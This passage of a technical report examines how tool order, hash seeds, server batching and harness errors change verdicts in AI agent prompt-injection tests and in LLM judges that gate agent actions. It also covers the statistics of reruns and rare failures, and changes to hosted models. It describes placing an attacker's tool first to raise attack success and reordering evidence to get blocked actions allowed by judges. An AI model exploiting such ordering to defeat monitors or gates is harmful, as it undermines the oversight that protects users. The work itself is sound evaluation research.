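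Two seeds sometimes put the tools in the same order by chance, so Bounite and Iklassov could check without a new experiment that the seed acts only through the order of the tools. In 20,770 comparisons of the same case under two seeds, the order matched 5,439 times, and the verdict never differed in those. It differed in 1,313 of the other 15,331. They also ran InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two other tests of attacks on agents. InjecAgent lists its tools in a fixed order, and a new hash seed changed none of its 397 verdicts. In AgentDojo the seed affects the order of simulated participants, and a new seed changed the verdict in 6 of the 35 cases where it alters what the agent sees.

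### An alphabetical list puts the attacker first

Sorting the tools keeps their order from varying, but the attack success rate can depend on which sort is used. Bounite and Iklassov tried alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order with the same seed. For Llama-3.1-8B, 118 of the 400 attacks succeeded in reverse order and 193 in alphabetical order, a difference of almost 19 percentage points. The rate was also more than 6 points higher in alphabetical order for two other agents, and it changed by at most 2.5 points for the remaining four.

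The increase comes from the way the tools are named. The attackers' tools have names with capital letters, such as DiagnosisManipulation, while all the legitimate tools have lower-case names with underscores. Standard text sorting places capitals before lower-case letters, so alphabetical order always puts the attacker's tool first. The increase occurs in models that tend to pick the first tool in a list.

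The rule also affects comparisons between agents. In reverse order, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B look almost equally vulnerable, with success rates 0.4 points apart. In alphabetical order, the gap is about 12.6 points. Llama-3.1-70B looks safer than Qwen3.5-9B in reverse order but more vulnerable in alphabetical order.

Both runs would pass a replay, but neither replay would show that the number depends on a sorting rule that nobody chose for a reason related to safety. Recording such a choice makes it visible, but measuring its effect requires a run with a different choice.

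The right rate of the two depends on what the tester wants to claim. If attackers can decide where their tool appears in the list, 48.2% is the right rate for Llama-3.1-8B, because they would choose the first position. If they cannot, an average over many random orders describes the agent better.

### Reordering the evidence for a judge

The next experiment tested judges, often called gates, that check an agent's actions while it works. A gate reads the company's policy, the conversation so far and the agent's proposed action, then allows the action, blocks it or passes it to a person. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven judges the same 98 proposed actions from a customer-service test several times, changing only the order of the parts of the file.

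When the order changed, the steadiest judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7% of the proposals. Two other judges changed theirs on 17% and 26%, one on 65%, and three small open models on about 90%. When a judge read the same file again in the same order, its decision changed on at most 4 proposals, so the order caused nearly all the changes. For the three steadiest judges, every change was between allowing and blocking.

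This is a security problem as well as a measurement problem, because whoever submits the request also arranges the file. The six judges other than Gemini each allowed 71% to 86% of the proposals they had not allowed in the original order when they saw them in some other order. The steadiest of the six had only five such proposals and allowed four, so its percentage is very uncertain. Because the proposals came without correct answers, the experiment shows that the judges were inconsistent but cannot show which decisions were mistakes.

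Bounite and Iklassov did not try this with judges that score safety tests. Those judges also read a file with several parts, such as a request, an answer and a set of rules, so shuffling them on a sample of cases would be a good way to check whether the verdicts depend on the order of the parts.

### New servers and crashed runs

Restarted servers also changed verdicts in other tests, though by less than the 116 of 397 on which two copies of a server disagreed. Before some later comparisons, Bounite and Iklassov started new servers and repeated earlier runs with the same seed and settings. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B reproduced all 400 verdicts. Gemma-3-27B differed in 19 and 16 verdicts in its two repeats, and Qwen3-32B in 52 and 63. For Qwen3-32B, a new server changed more verdicts than a new hash seed did (32 to 42). The two agents that failed to reproduce their verdicts were ones the researchers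 had spread over two GPUs.

They also measured what happens when the server batches requests, as most servers do. For four agents, runs with an identical seed then differed in 1.4% to 6.3% of the verdicts. Small differences in rounding therefore do change verdicts, though far less often than they change the wording. In the same setting, a new hash seed changed 6.7% to 15.1% of the verdicts. An auditor who did not know how much verdicts vary when the seed stays the same would attribute all of that change to the new seed.

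The harness can also produce verdicts for cases that never ran. Agent Security Bench begins each conversation with two system messages, which give the model instructions before the user's task. The software that formats messages for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-9B accepts only one system message, so it rejects these requests. Bounite and Iklassov mistakenly started four runs without correcting for this, and the server rejected all 400 requests in each. The harness can only record an attack as a success or a failure, so it recorded 400 failed attacks per run and reported an attack success rate of 0%, which looks like perfect safety.

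A partial failure is harder to notice. One of the defences puts delimiters around the user's task, and with Mistral-Nemo-12B this made the server reject 64 to 71 of the 400 cases, compared with 4 without the defence. The harness calculated an attack success rate of 30.0% with the defence and about 30.5% without it, so the defence seemed to do nothing. Among the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defence raised the attack success rate from 30.3% to 35.6%.

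Bounite and Iklassov therefore add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases that ended in an error before the agent could act. The tester leaves these cases out of the rate but reports how many there were, because each could have received either of the other two verdicts. In one of the runs with delimiters, the rate over all 400 cases could lie between 30.0% and 47.8%.

When an agent runs properly but does nothing, the attacks on it really do fail. Testers can show this inactivity by reporting how often the agent used any tool. The delimiters lowered the attack success rate against Qwen3.5-9B by about 8 points, but they also cut the share of cases in which it used any tool from 80.8% to 44.2%. In the cases where it still acted, attacks succeeded as often as before. With the same defence, Qwen3-8B used tools far more often, and the attack success rate rose by 18 to 20 points.

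### An order that depends on a recorded key

To take the hash seed out of the test, Bounite and Iklassov replaced the Python set with what they call a *keyed order*. It works in four steps:

1. The evaluator draws a long random number, the key, and records it.
2. For each case, the harness combines the key with the case's name, which gives a separate key for that case.
3. The harness puts each tool's content and the case's key through a hash function, which turns them into a random-looking number.
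4. The agent sees the tools sorted by these numbers, lowest first.

Anyone with the key can reproduce the resulting shuffle, regardless of the order in which the tools arrive or the hash seed Python uses. The tools' names can't systematically put one kind first, because a capital letter has no predictable effect on the hash.

With a keyed order, changing the hash seed changed none of the 400 verdicts for any of the seven agents. With the original code, the same change had altered between 7 and 59 verdicts. The researchers repeated a run for three of the agents on another machine four days later and got the same verdicts.

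The keyed order lets the evaluator control the variation that comes from tool order and average over it, but it does not make the agents less sensitive to that order. Two keys gave Llama-3.1-8B different verdicts on 13.6% of the cases, close to the 14.2% for two hash seeds. Averaged over twelve keys, the model's attack success rate was 38.1%, between the 29.5% and 48.2% of the two sorted lists. Averaging also makes it possible to test for small effects of a defence, as the next section explains. As with seeds, the evaluator has to commit to the keys before the runs start.

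A keyed order works only for items whose order carries no meaning, such as tools or separate pieces of evidence. It does not work for the turns of a conversation, because shuffling them changes the content. It also does not prevent the differences that a new copy of the server introduces, which probably arise in the model's arithmetic.

For gates, Bounite and Iklassov recommend showing the evidence in three keyed orders and accepting a decision only if it is the same in all three. To test this, they evaluated each proposal twice with different sets of orders. With one order per evaluation, the two decisions contradicted each other on 3% to 47% of the proposals, depending on the judge. With three, they did so on 0% to 2%. The method requires three times as many model calls and leaves some proposals undecided, which a person must then check or the system must refuse. The three steadiest judges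 left 5% to 11% undecided, and the other four left 38% to 65%.

### Larger agents on ordinary tasks

Both studies are preprints and mainly use open models much smaller than the ones that safety tests most often concern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper from Princeton University, reports repeated tests on 15 commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks contain no attacks. One set comes from a simulated airline help desk, the other from GAIA, a collection of research questions that require web searches and work with files.

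Each agent did every task five times at temperature 0, or at the provider's default for models that don't accept a temperature. If p is the share of the five runs that succeeded, the consistency of the results on that task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Princeton's website of current results, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows agents' averages between 0.55 and 0.87. Because a task with mixed results scores 0.64 to 0.96 below 1, even the most consistent agent must have had mixed results on roughly 14% to 20% of its tasks, and the least consistent on 47% to 70%.

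Agents with the same success rate can differ a great deal in consistency. Two agents on the site each solve about 50% of the tasks, but one has a consistency of 0.55 and the other 0.67. Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that if an agent always fails on the same tasks, its developers can find and fix the failures or avoid using it for those tasks, but they can do neither if the failures change from run to run. The comment asks NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

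Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to approach a task. This makes it less likely that the instability in the experiments with small models would disappear at a larger scale, though the finding may not apply to refusals, which are much shorter tasks than airline bookings. Some of the variation may also have come from outside the models, because the testers did not control the providers' servers and a web search can return different pages on different days.

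Rabanser and colleagues also deliberately changed the environment, for example by reordering the fields in a tool's reply or writing dates in another format. The agents kept 82% to 100% of their original success rate, and the researchers consider them robust to such changes. But this measure compares two averages, and on Agent Security Bench a new hash seed changed a sixth of the verdicts while hardly moving the averages. A task-by-task comparison would show whether the environment changes also altered individual results.

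The Princeton results changed because of a choice in the scoring code. The first version of the paper used a formula for consistency that divided one measure of spread by another and overestimated the first by a factor of 5/4. Any task with mixed results therefore got a score of 0, whether the agent had succeeded four times out of five or two. Four readers independently noticed the error, which a replay would have reproduced, and the researchers corrected the formula.

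The harness had faults as well. For the GAIA tasks, the file with each question also contained the correct answer, and the agent could open it. Agents could also find the answers on public websites, and in many cases the researchers saw them go straight to such a copy. A missing software component made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, and an agent that fails a task five times out of five has a consistency of 1.

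## The statistics of agreement and of a pass

An auditor who re-runs a test with fresh keys will rarely get exactly the developer's attack success rate, so both need to know how large a difference still counts as agreement. For Llama-3.1-8B on the 400 cases of Agent Security Bench, a difference of up to about 3.6 percentage points counts, a limit the auditor can calculate from the changed-verdict share. The auditor can use similar arithmetic to interpret a *pass*, a result that meets the test's threshold, such as no successful attack in the listed cases.

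### New cases or the same cases again

A measured rate is uncertain for two reasons. A tester who had collected other cases would have got a different rate, and so might a tester who ran the same cases again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide by a researcher at Anthropic, writes the total uncertainty as a sum. Let p(c) be the probability that the attack in case c succeeds. If the tester picks n cases independently from a large pool and runs each once, then

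variance of the rate = (variance of p(c) between cases + average of p(c) × (1 − p(c))) / n

The second term measures instability on the same case. It is zero if every attack either always succeeds or always fails.

How much of this sum matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) uses *benchmark accuracy* for performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* for performance on all similar questions. An auditor who repeats the developer's cases is checking a claim about a fixed set, so the choice of cases adds no uncertainty. It does add uncertainty if the developer claims that the result also holds for similar cases.

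### From changed verdicts to a tolerance

Nobody can observe p(c) directly, but anyone with two runs can count the verdicts that differ. Two independent runs disagree on case c if the attack succeeds in one and fails in the other, which has the probability 2 × p(c) × (1 − p(c)). That is twice the variance of a single verdict. The average variance of a verdict is therefore half the changed-verdict share. For n cases and K runs, each with its own random key, Bounite and Iklassov obtain

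variance of the rate = changed-verdict share / (2 × n × K)

Llama-3.1-8B got different verdicts under two keys on 13.6% of the cases. For one run of 400 cases, the variance is 0.136 / 800 = 0.00017, so the standard deviation is 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. Averaging eight runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.5 points.

When an auditor and a developer each make one run, the difference between their rates has twice the variance of one rate, so its standard deviation is about 1.84 points. If both report honestly, about 95% of differences will fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so the tolerance is 3.6 points. Counting cases gives about the same tolerance. About 54 of the 400 verdicts will change between the runs, each equally likely to change in either direction. The net change behaves like heads minus tails in 54 coin tosses, which is typically around 7 and rarely more than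 14, and 14 of 400 cases is 3.5 points.

An auditor can tighten the tolerance by doing more runs. With eight audit runs and one developer run, it falls to 2.7 points, but no number of further audit runs would bring it below 2.6, because the developer's single run is still noisy.

An auditor who forgot that both runs used the same cases would get a much looser limit. At an attack success rate of 38.1%, the usual formula for independent samples gives a standard deviation of 2.4 points for each run and a tolerance of 6.7 points for the difference between them. A re-run 5 points off would then count as agreement. Miller recommends comparing scores case by case for the same reason, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, automates such comparisons.

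The auditor should estimate the share of verdicts that change between runs by comparing its own runs under different keys. If it compared the developer's run with the audit run instead, a real change in the model would raise that share and widen the tolerance, making the change harder to detect.

A difference within the tolerance can also hide a real change, so it helps to check which way the verdicts changed. When Bounite and Iklassov switched Llama-3.1-8B from reverse alphabetical to alphabetical tool order, 93 verdicts changed, 84 of them towards a successful attack. If each changed verdict were equally likely to go either way, the two directions would differ by more than 19 cases only about once in twenty comparisons. Here they differed by 75. *McNemar's test* formalises this check by ignoring the unchanged cases and calculating how often coin tosses would give a split at least this lopsided.

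### When cases do not vary independently

The variance formula holds only if the verdicts of different cases vary independently. A keyed order gives each case its own shuffle, so independence is plausible on a server that runs one request at a time. But a single Python hash seed orders every set in the program. In Agent Security Bench, the forty cases of one agent role share the same two harmless tools. A seed that puts those tools early in the list probably does so in many of the forty cases, and their verdicts then shift together.

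| Agent | Changed-verdict share between two keys | Standard deviation by the formula | Measured over twelve keys | Measured over four to six hash seeds | Tolerance between two single keyed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.6% | 1.3 points | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The formula matches the measurements well with keys. With hash seeds, the variance was 1.7 times the prediction on average across the seven agents. Simulations with independent cases produced a ratio that large only 1.6% of the time. Based on the measured spread over hash seeds, the tolerance for Llama-3.1-8B would be about 5.8 points instead of 3.6, though that estimate uses only five seeds.

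Tests that assume independence then produce false positives. Bounite and Iklassov drew pairs of undefended runs of Llama-3.1-8B under different hash seeds and applied McNemar's test at the 5% level. The difference was significant in 22.3% of the draws, although neither run had a defence.

Lowering the temperature makes re-runs agree better, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In his example, the probability of a correct answer to true/false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the model always gets right the questions it usually got right before, and always gets the others wrong. This removes the variance within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

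On Agent Security Bench, extra runs help less than in Miller's example even without that change. For Llama-3.1-8B, differences between runs on the same cases make up about 29% of the variance, and differences between cases make up the rest. If the 400 cases were a random sample, one run would estimate the rate for similar cases with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Unlimited re-runs would lower that only to about 2.0, and going lower would require more cases.

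### Three tests of a defence

Developers also need to know whether a difference between two systems, such as an agent with and without a defence, is larger than the noise. Bounite and Iklassov used three tests to check this for the defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result.

The *margin test* allows for the worst case, in which every verdict the seed changes shifts the measured effect in the same direction. The tester runs each system under two seeds and counts the verdicts that differ. If the seed changes a share m(A) of the verdicts without the defence and m(B) with it, the effect can shift by at most m(A) + m(B). The tester attributes the effect to the defence only if it exceeds this margin under both seeds. For the reminder on Llama-3.1-8B, 59 and 44 of 400 verdicts changed, so the margin was 103/400, or 25.8 points, far more than the measured drops of 4.5 and 1.8 points.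 The defence that wraps the task in a warning passed on Mistral-Nemo-12B, with drops of 26.2 and 25.1 points against a margin of 6.2.

The margin test works even if an interested party picked the seeds, as long as no other seed changes more verdicts than the measured ones did. That condition does not always hold. The warning also passed the test on Llama-3.1-8B, where the smaller of its two drops was 21.2 points and the margin was 20.2 points. When the researchers based the margin on the two most different seeds, it rose to 22.5 points and the result no longer passed.

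The *randomisation test* needs several runs of each system, each with its own random key. If the defence does nothing, a defended run is another run of the same agent, and swapping the labels "defended" and "undefended" should make no difference. The tester tries every way of dividing the runs into two groups and checks how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With six runs per group there are 924 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/924, or about 0.002. With four runs per group, the minimum is 0.029, which is too large to be significant after correcting for tests of six defence-agent pairs. The test requires random, independent keys and otherwise identical running conditions, but cases need not vary independently.

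The *matched test* runs both systems under the same keys, so that each case has the same tool order with and without the defence. This removes chance differences between the keys each group gets. Under the six keys used for the defended runs, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B was 1.6 points more vulnerable than under the other six, which had masked part of the reminder's effect. The test takes the difference between the two systems under each key and tries every combination of plus and minus signs for these differences. With eight keys there are 256 combinations. If all eight differences point the same way, only two combinations are as extreme, which gives a p-value of 0.008. The tester has to assume that the differences are independent and, if the defence does nothing, symmetric around zero.

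| Test | Runs for each system | Result for the reminder on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Two seeds | Drops of 4.5 and 1.8 points, margin 25.8: not attributable |
| Randomisation | Six keys, different for each system | Drop of 3.2 points, p = 0.013 |
| Matched | Eight keys, the same for both systems | Drop of 4.8 points, p = 0.016 |

The p-values include the correction for multiple comparisons. Only the matched result comes from a test the researchers fixed in advance. The drop appeared under all eight keys and ranged from 3.5 to 6.0 points.

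A "not attributable" result therefore means that, in the worst case, another seed could have produced the difference, not that the defence had no effect. On Qwen3-32B, the reminder lowered the attack success rate by 18.5 and 16.0 points under the two seeds, less than the margin of 21.0. It very probably works there, since the undefended agent's rate varied by only 1.8 points across four seeds. Reading "not attributable" as "no effect" is more dangerous when a defence does harm. Delimiters around the task raised Mistral-Nemo-12B's rate by more than 5 points under both seeds, against a margin of 9.7, so a developer who reported "no effect" would be hiding a likely weakness.

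To measure this caution, Bounite and Iklassov planted drops of known size by making a random set of cases fail in every run of one group, then checked which tests detected them. With six keys per group, the randomisation test detected a 3-point drop in all 2,000 trials and a 2-point drop in 74.5%. McNemar's test on a single pair of runs detected the 3-point drop in 29.5% of trials and the 2-point drop in 12.8%. The margin test did not detect either drop, or even one of 10 points. All trials reused the same twelve runs of Llama-3.1-8B, so the percentages are only a rough guide for other agents.

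To claim that a defence has no effect that matters, a developer has to show that any effect is small. The results for the reminder on Qwen3.5-9B come close to showing this. The matched test found no significant difference, and the differences under the eight keys were all between −0.2 and +1.0 points.

### What NIST's mixed models add

Keller and colleagues propose estimating the two sources of uncertainty together with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, applied to attacks, it would look like this:

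log(p / (1 − p)) = vulnerability of the system + strength of the attack in this case

The tester estimates both terms from repeated runs of several systems on the same cases. Treating the strengths as random draws from one distribution, usually a bell curve, lets the tester generalise to cases outside the test.

The researchers tried this on 22 commercial models and three tests of knowledge and reasoning. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the mixed model gave similar scores to simple averaging for generalized accuracy, but with narrower uncertainty intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not in their estimated accuracy on similar questions.

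The method also separates variation between questions from variation in answers to the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning puzzles. On word problems about small tables, they answered any given question fairly consistently, and the questions differed more in difficulty. On puzzles about logical fallacies, the questions were closer in difficulty, but answers to the same question varied more. An auditor should therefore allow a wider tolerance for the fallacy puzzles, despite the equal averages.

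The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, some of which the tester can check against the data. This is hard when almost every attack fails, because a few successes give little evidence of how attack strengths are distributed. When no attack succeeds, a simpler calculation is more useful.

### No successes in 400 cases

If no attack succeeds in any run, the changed-verdict share is zero and the variance formula gives a variance of zero. That looks like certainty, but a rare success may simply not have come up yet. Medical researchers have the same problem when a small trial shows no side effects, and Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the solution. If each of n independent trials has the probability p of a harmful event, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at the 95% level is the rate at which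 a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 400 independent cases, this gives 0.75%, so a clean result is compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 1 in 133. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so p is roughly 3/n. This shortcut is called the *rule of three*.

Carter and Woolson use the formula in reverse to plan trials. The cancer drug cisplatin damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive an added treatment and none of them loses any hearing, that is enough to show with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models.

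| True attack success rate | Chance of a clean result in 400 cases | Cases needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 67% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 96% | 29,956 |

A system that fails once in a thousand cases passes a 400-case test two times out of three. Kaur concludes that public safety tests, most of which have a few hundred to about two thousand cases, can give good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones. Suppose a developer claims to have halved the rate of harmful answers. With an old rate of 1%, a 520-case test with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely if the claim is true as if the rate is unchanged. With an old rate of 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely.

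The limit also depends on how well the tester detects successful attacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the search for side effects was before trusting a report that there were none. If a judge misses half of all successful attacks, the upper limit on the true success rate after 400 clean verdicts is about 1.5% instead of 0.75%.

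Three clean runs of the same 400 cases under different random keys make 1,200 trials, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.25% on the average success rate for those cases. The limit for similar cases that are not on the list may still be close to 0.75%, because the runs contain no more than 400 different cases. Replaying a run with the same seed on a deterministic server adds no evidence about either rate.

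Test cases that resemble each other may give less information than the same number of independent ones. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each group of related cases and ρ is the correlation within groups. Agent Security Bench has 400 cases in ten groups of forty. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 82 independent cases, and a result with no failures would still be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 4%. Kaur treats such corrected counts as approximate. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error of a model's score.

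Developers don't always publish enough to make the correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful answers. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that lead to harmful answers but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

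### A hundred attempts at a small rate

A rate of 0.75% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 0.75% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 53% in 100 attempts and 95% in 400, the number of cases in the test. The 95% follows from the rule of three, which gives the success rate at which 400 trials would all fail only 5% of the time.

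In the Llama 2 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, half of the 50 plain requests succeeded within 100 attempts. If all the requests were equally hard, each attempt would have had about a 0.7% chance of success, and a single pass through the 50 requests would have produced no successes about 71% of the time.

Requests are not equally hard, however, which changes the calculation. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes repeated attempts at one request from attempts that each use a newly drawn request. Suppose that 0.75% of requests always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one request at random and tries it 100 times has a 0.75% chance of succeeding at least once, while one who draws a new request each time has a 53% chance. Real systems lie between this extreme and equal difficulty.

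The mix of easy and hard requests also affects how much extra attempts help. If all requests are equally hard, doubling the number of attempts squares the share that have not yet worked, so 50% becomes 25%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this share falls much more slowly if enough requests have success rates close to zero. After many attempts, each doubling then reduces it only by a constant factor. A tester who assumes equal difficulty when extrapolating from 10 attempts to 10,000 may therefore be badly wrong.

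*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that extra attempts alone can raise the success rate of any attack, so a report of a pass needs to give the number of attempts per case. It should also say what counts as one trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

All of these limits apply only to trials drawn in the same way as the tested ones. If a model gives harmful answers only to requests in one dialect, and the tester's source contains almost no such requests, a clean result in 400 cases is very likely even if the model fails on nearly every request in that dialect. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. Average similarity in vocabulary was 0.18 among requests within the test sets and 0.057 between the test sets and the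 real messages. Those messages were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test sets resemble real attacks. The 0.75% limit does not bound the failure rate when an attacker chooses inputs that the tester's source would rarely or never produce.

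## Hosted models that change between one test and the next

The tolerances from the last section apply only if both runs test the same system. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's servers, which testers reach over the internet, and the provider can change what runs under the model's name between two tests. The model's outputs also vary without any such change, because the servers batch requests from many users.

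### Identical runs through a commercial service

Bounite and Iklassov ran the Agent Security Bench cases on two Google models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, through commercial interfaces. Between identical runs, 13.8% of the verdicts changed for Flash and 8.1% for Argon. On their own server, identical runs always gave the same verdicts, so they could attribute every change between runs with different hash seeds to the seed. On the commercial services, they could not separate the seed's effect from the service's own variation, so they left both models out of their comparison of seeds.

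Counting changed verdicts works badly when repeated runs under the same seed often disagree. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time under one seed and 60% of the time under another. Two runs under the first seed disagree with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. One run under each seed disagrees with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is also 0.5, even though the attack succeeds more often under the second seed. A tester can detect the difference only by comparing success rates, and for a single case, an 80% chance of detecting it takes nearly 400 runs under each seed.

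With the variance formula, Flash's floor gives a tolerance of about 3.6 percentage points between two single runs of 400 cases, and Argon's gives 2.8. These figures assume that verdicts vary independently from case to case, which is doubtful on a hosted service because a change by the provider can push many verdicts in the same direction. Identical runs spread over several days would reveal such shifts better than two runs made back to back.

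The floor also depends on the test. On the 35 AgentDojo cases that a seed can affect, neither Gemini model's outcomes changed between identical runs. If Flash's floor had been 13.8% on these cases, the chance of seeing no changes would have been less than 1%, so Flash was probably steadier on this test. Argon's result is weaker evidence of stability, since seeing no changes in 35 cases is compatible with a floor of up to about 8%. For K2-Horizon-375B, an open model that the researchers reached through its developer's service, 10 of the 35 outcomes changed. An auditor therefore has to measure the floor separately for each model and test.

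### What a tester can still set

To help testers repeat a run, OpenAI used to let them send a seed with each request and returned a *system fingerprint* with the reply. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes the fingerprint as an identifier for the current combination of model weights, infrastructure and other settings. If it changed while the request stayed the same, the tester knew that OpenAI had changed something on its servers. OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, still lists the seed and the fingerprint but marks both as deprecated, so testers should not rely on them.

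These tools did not guarantee identical answers. OpenAI promised only a best effort to return the same answer for the same seed. Microsoft, which also sells access to models with the same two settings, warns in *Reproducible output* that answers can vary even when the seed and the fingerprint both match. Longer answers generally vary more, as one would expect if a single changed token alters everything after it.

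Google makes the same limited promise about seeds for its Gemini models in *Content generation parameters*. Some of its newer models no longer respond to the temperature setting. In a blog post about two of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, the software developer Schmalbach points out that a request containing a temperature can still be valid, so a program may keep sending a setting that has no effect. A tester who did this would write "temperature 0" in the run record and mislead later readers.

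According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026 returns an error for any request that includes a temperature. Older versions already did so for Claude 4.7 and later models if the value differed from the default. An error is more useful to an auditor than having the setting silently ignored, but testers can no longer reduce the variation by choosing a low temperature.

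### One name, several systems

Providers do keep some things fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that each model ID refers to one unchanging set of weights. Up to the 4.5 generation, the full ID contained a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and a shorter alias pointed to the most recent dated version. From the 4.6 generation on, IDs have no date but still refer to a single version. In a run record, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is therefore an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" identifies a fixed model. OpenAI also offers dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07.

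A safety test of a hosted model measures the software around the model as well as its weights. Anthropic says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling software can change while the model's ID stays the same, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. A safety classifier is a separate program that checks for harmful requests or answers and can block them. Most customers may hardly notice when it is updated. But the classifier may stop most of the attacks in a jailbreak test, so an update could change the attack success rate a great deal even though the ID stays the same.

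In one of Bounite and Iklassov's runs with Gemini 4 Argon, a content filter of this kind crashed their program on 16 of the 400 cases, and over three runs it did so 54 times. The harness counted each crash as a failed attack, which gave an attack success rate of 18.0% instead of 18.8% for the remaining cases. Which figure is right depends on whether the claim is about the service or the model. A blocked request could reasonably count as a successful defence by the service, but it provides no evidence about the model.

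Open models have a similar problem, because several companies may offer the same model under the same name but store its weights at different numerical precision. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 at 4 bits, so rounding the weights can save a provider a lot of memory. The researchers also used rounded weights, at 4 bits for Llama-3.1-70B and 8 bits for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. They did not test any model at two levels of precision, so their results do not show how many verdicts rounding changes.

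The serving software can also change a model's output. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares the output of several programs for running models with that of a reference program, on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. It scores each pair of texts by the position of the first token that differs, and a score near 1 means the texts stay identical for most of their length. As with batching, the text can change without changing the safety verdict.

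A provider can also change what the model reads. It may allow less text than the model was built for, and if it cuts off the beginning of a long conversation, the model may not see its safety instructions or the attacker's planted text. The provider may also add a hidden prompt before the tester's. The tester's harness would record the same request with or without these changes.

### When the model is no longer available

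Testers can still run tests on a hosted model that has changed, but not once the provider has withdrawn it from the service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish withdrawal dates in advance, Google in *Model versions*.

| Provider | Notice | After the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | The standard interface refuses requests, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity |
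| Google | A published retirement date for each version | Requests typically fail with a "not found" error |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail, but Anthropic keeps the weights and hopes to make past models available again |

OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, which are the cases where an auditor might most want another look.

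Providers often retire models after little more than a year. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the date in its ID. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Anthropic says one drawback of retiring models is that researchers lose access to old models they need for comparative studies.

Model retirements make some published safety results harder to check. Anthropic retired Claude 2 in July 2025, so outsiders cannot rerun the 328 prompts from its model card to count the harmful answers that the card left out. Anthropic also retired Larsen's main judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on its own platforms in February 2026. Anyone re-scoring the stored answers there now has to use another judge, which could shift the flip rates.

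Cloud companies that resell a model can set different retirement dates, so an auditor may still be able to use it there after its developer retires it. Retirement dates can be hard to establish. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a question on Google's developer forum, a customer noted that one Google page gave 20 October 2026 for this model while another said that Google had announced no date. Test materials can disappear too. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for its platform for running tests and for the reusable prompts that customers keep on its servers. After that, a run record that refers to such a prompt without quoting it will not be enough to repeat the test.

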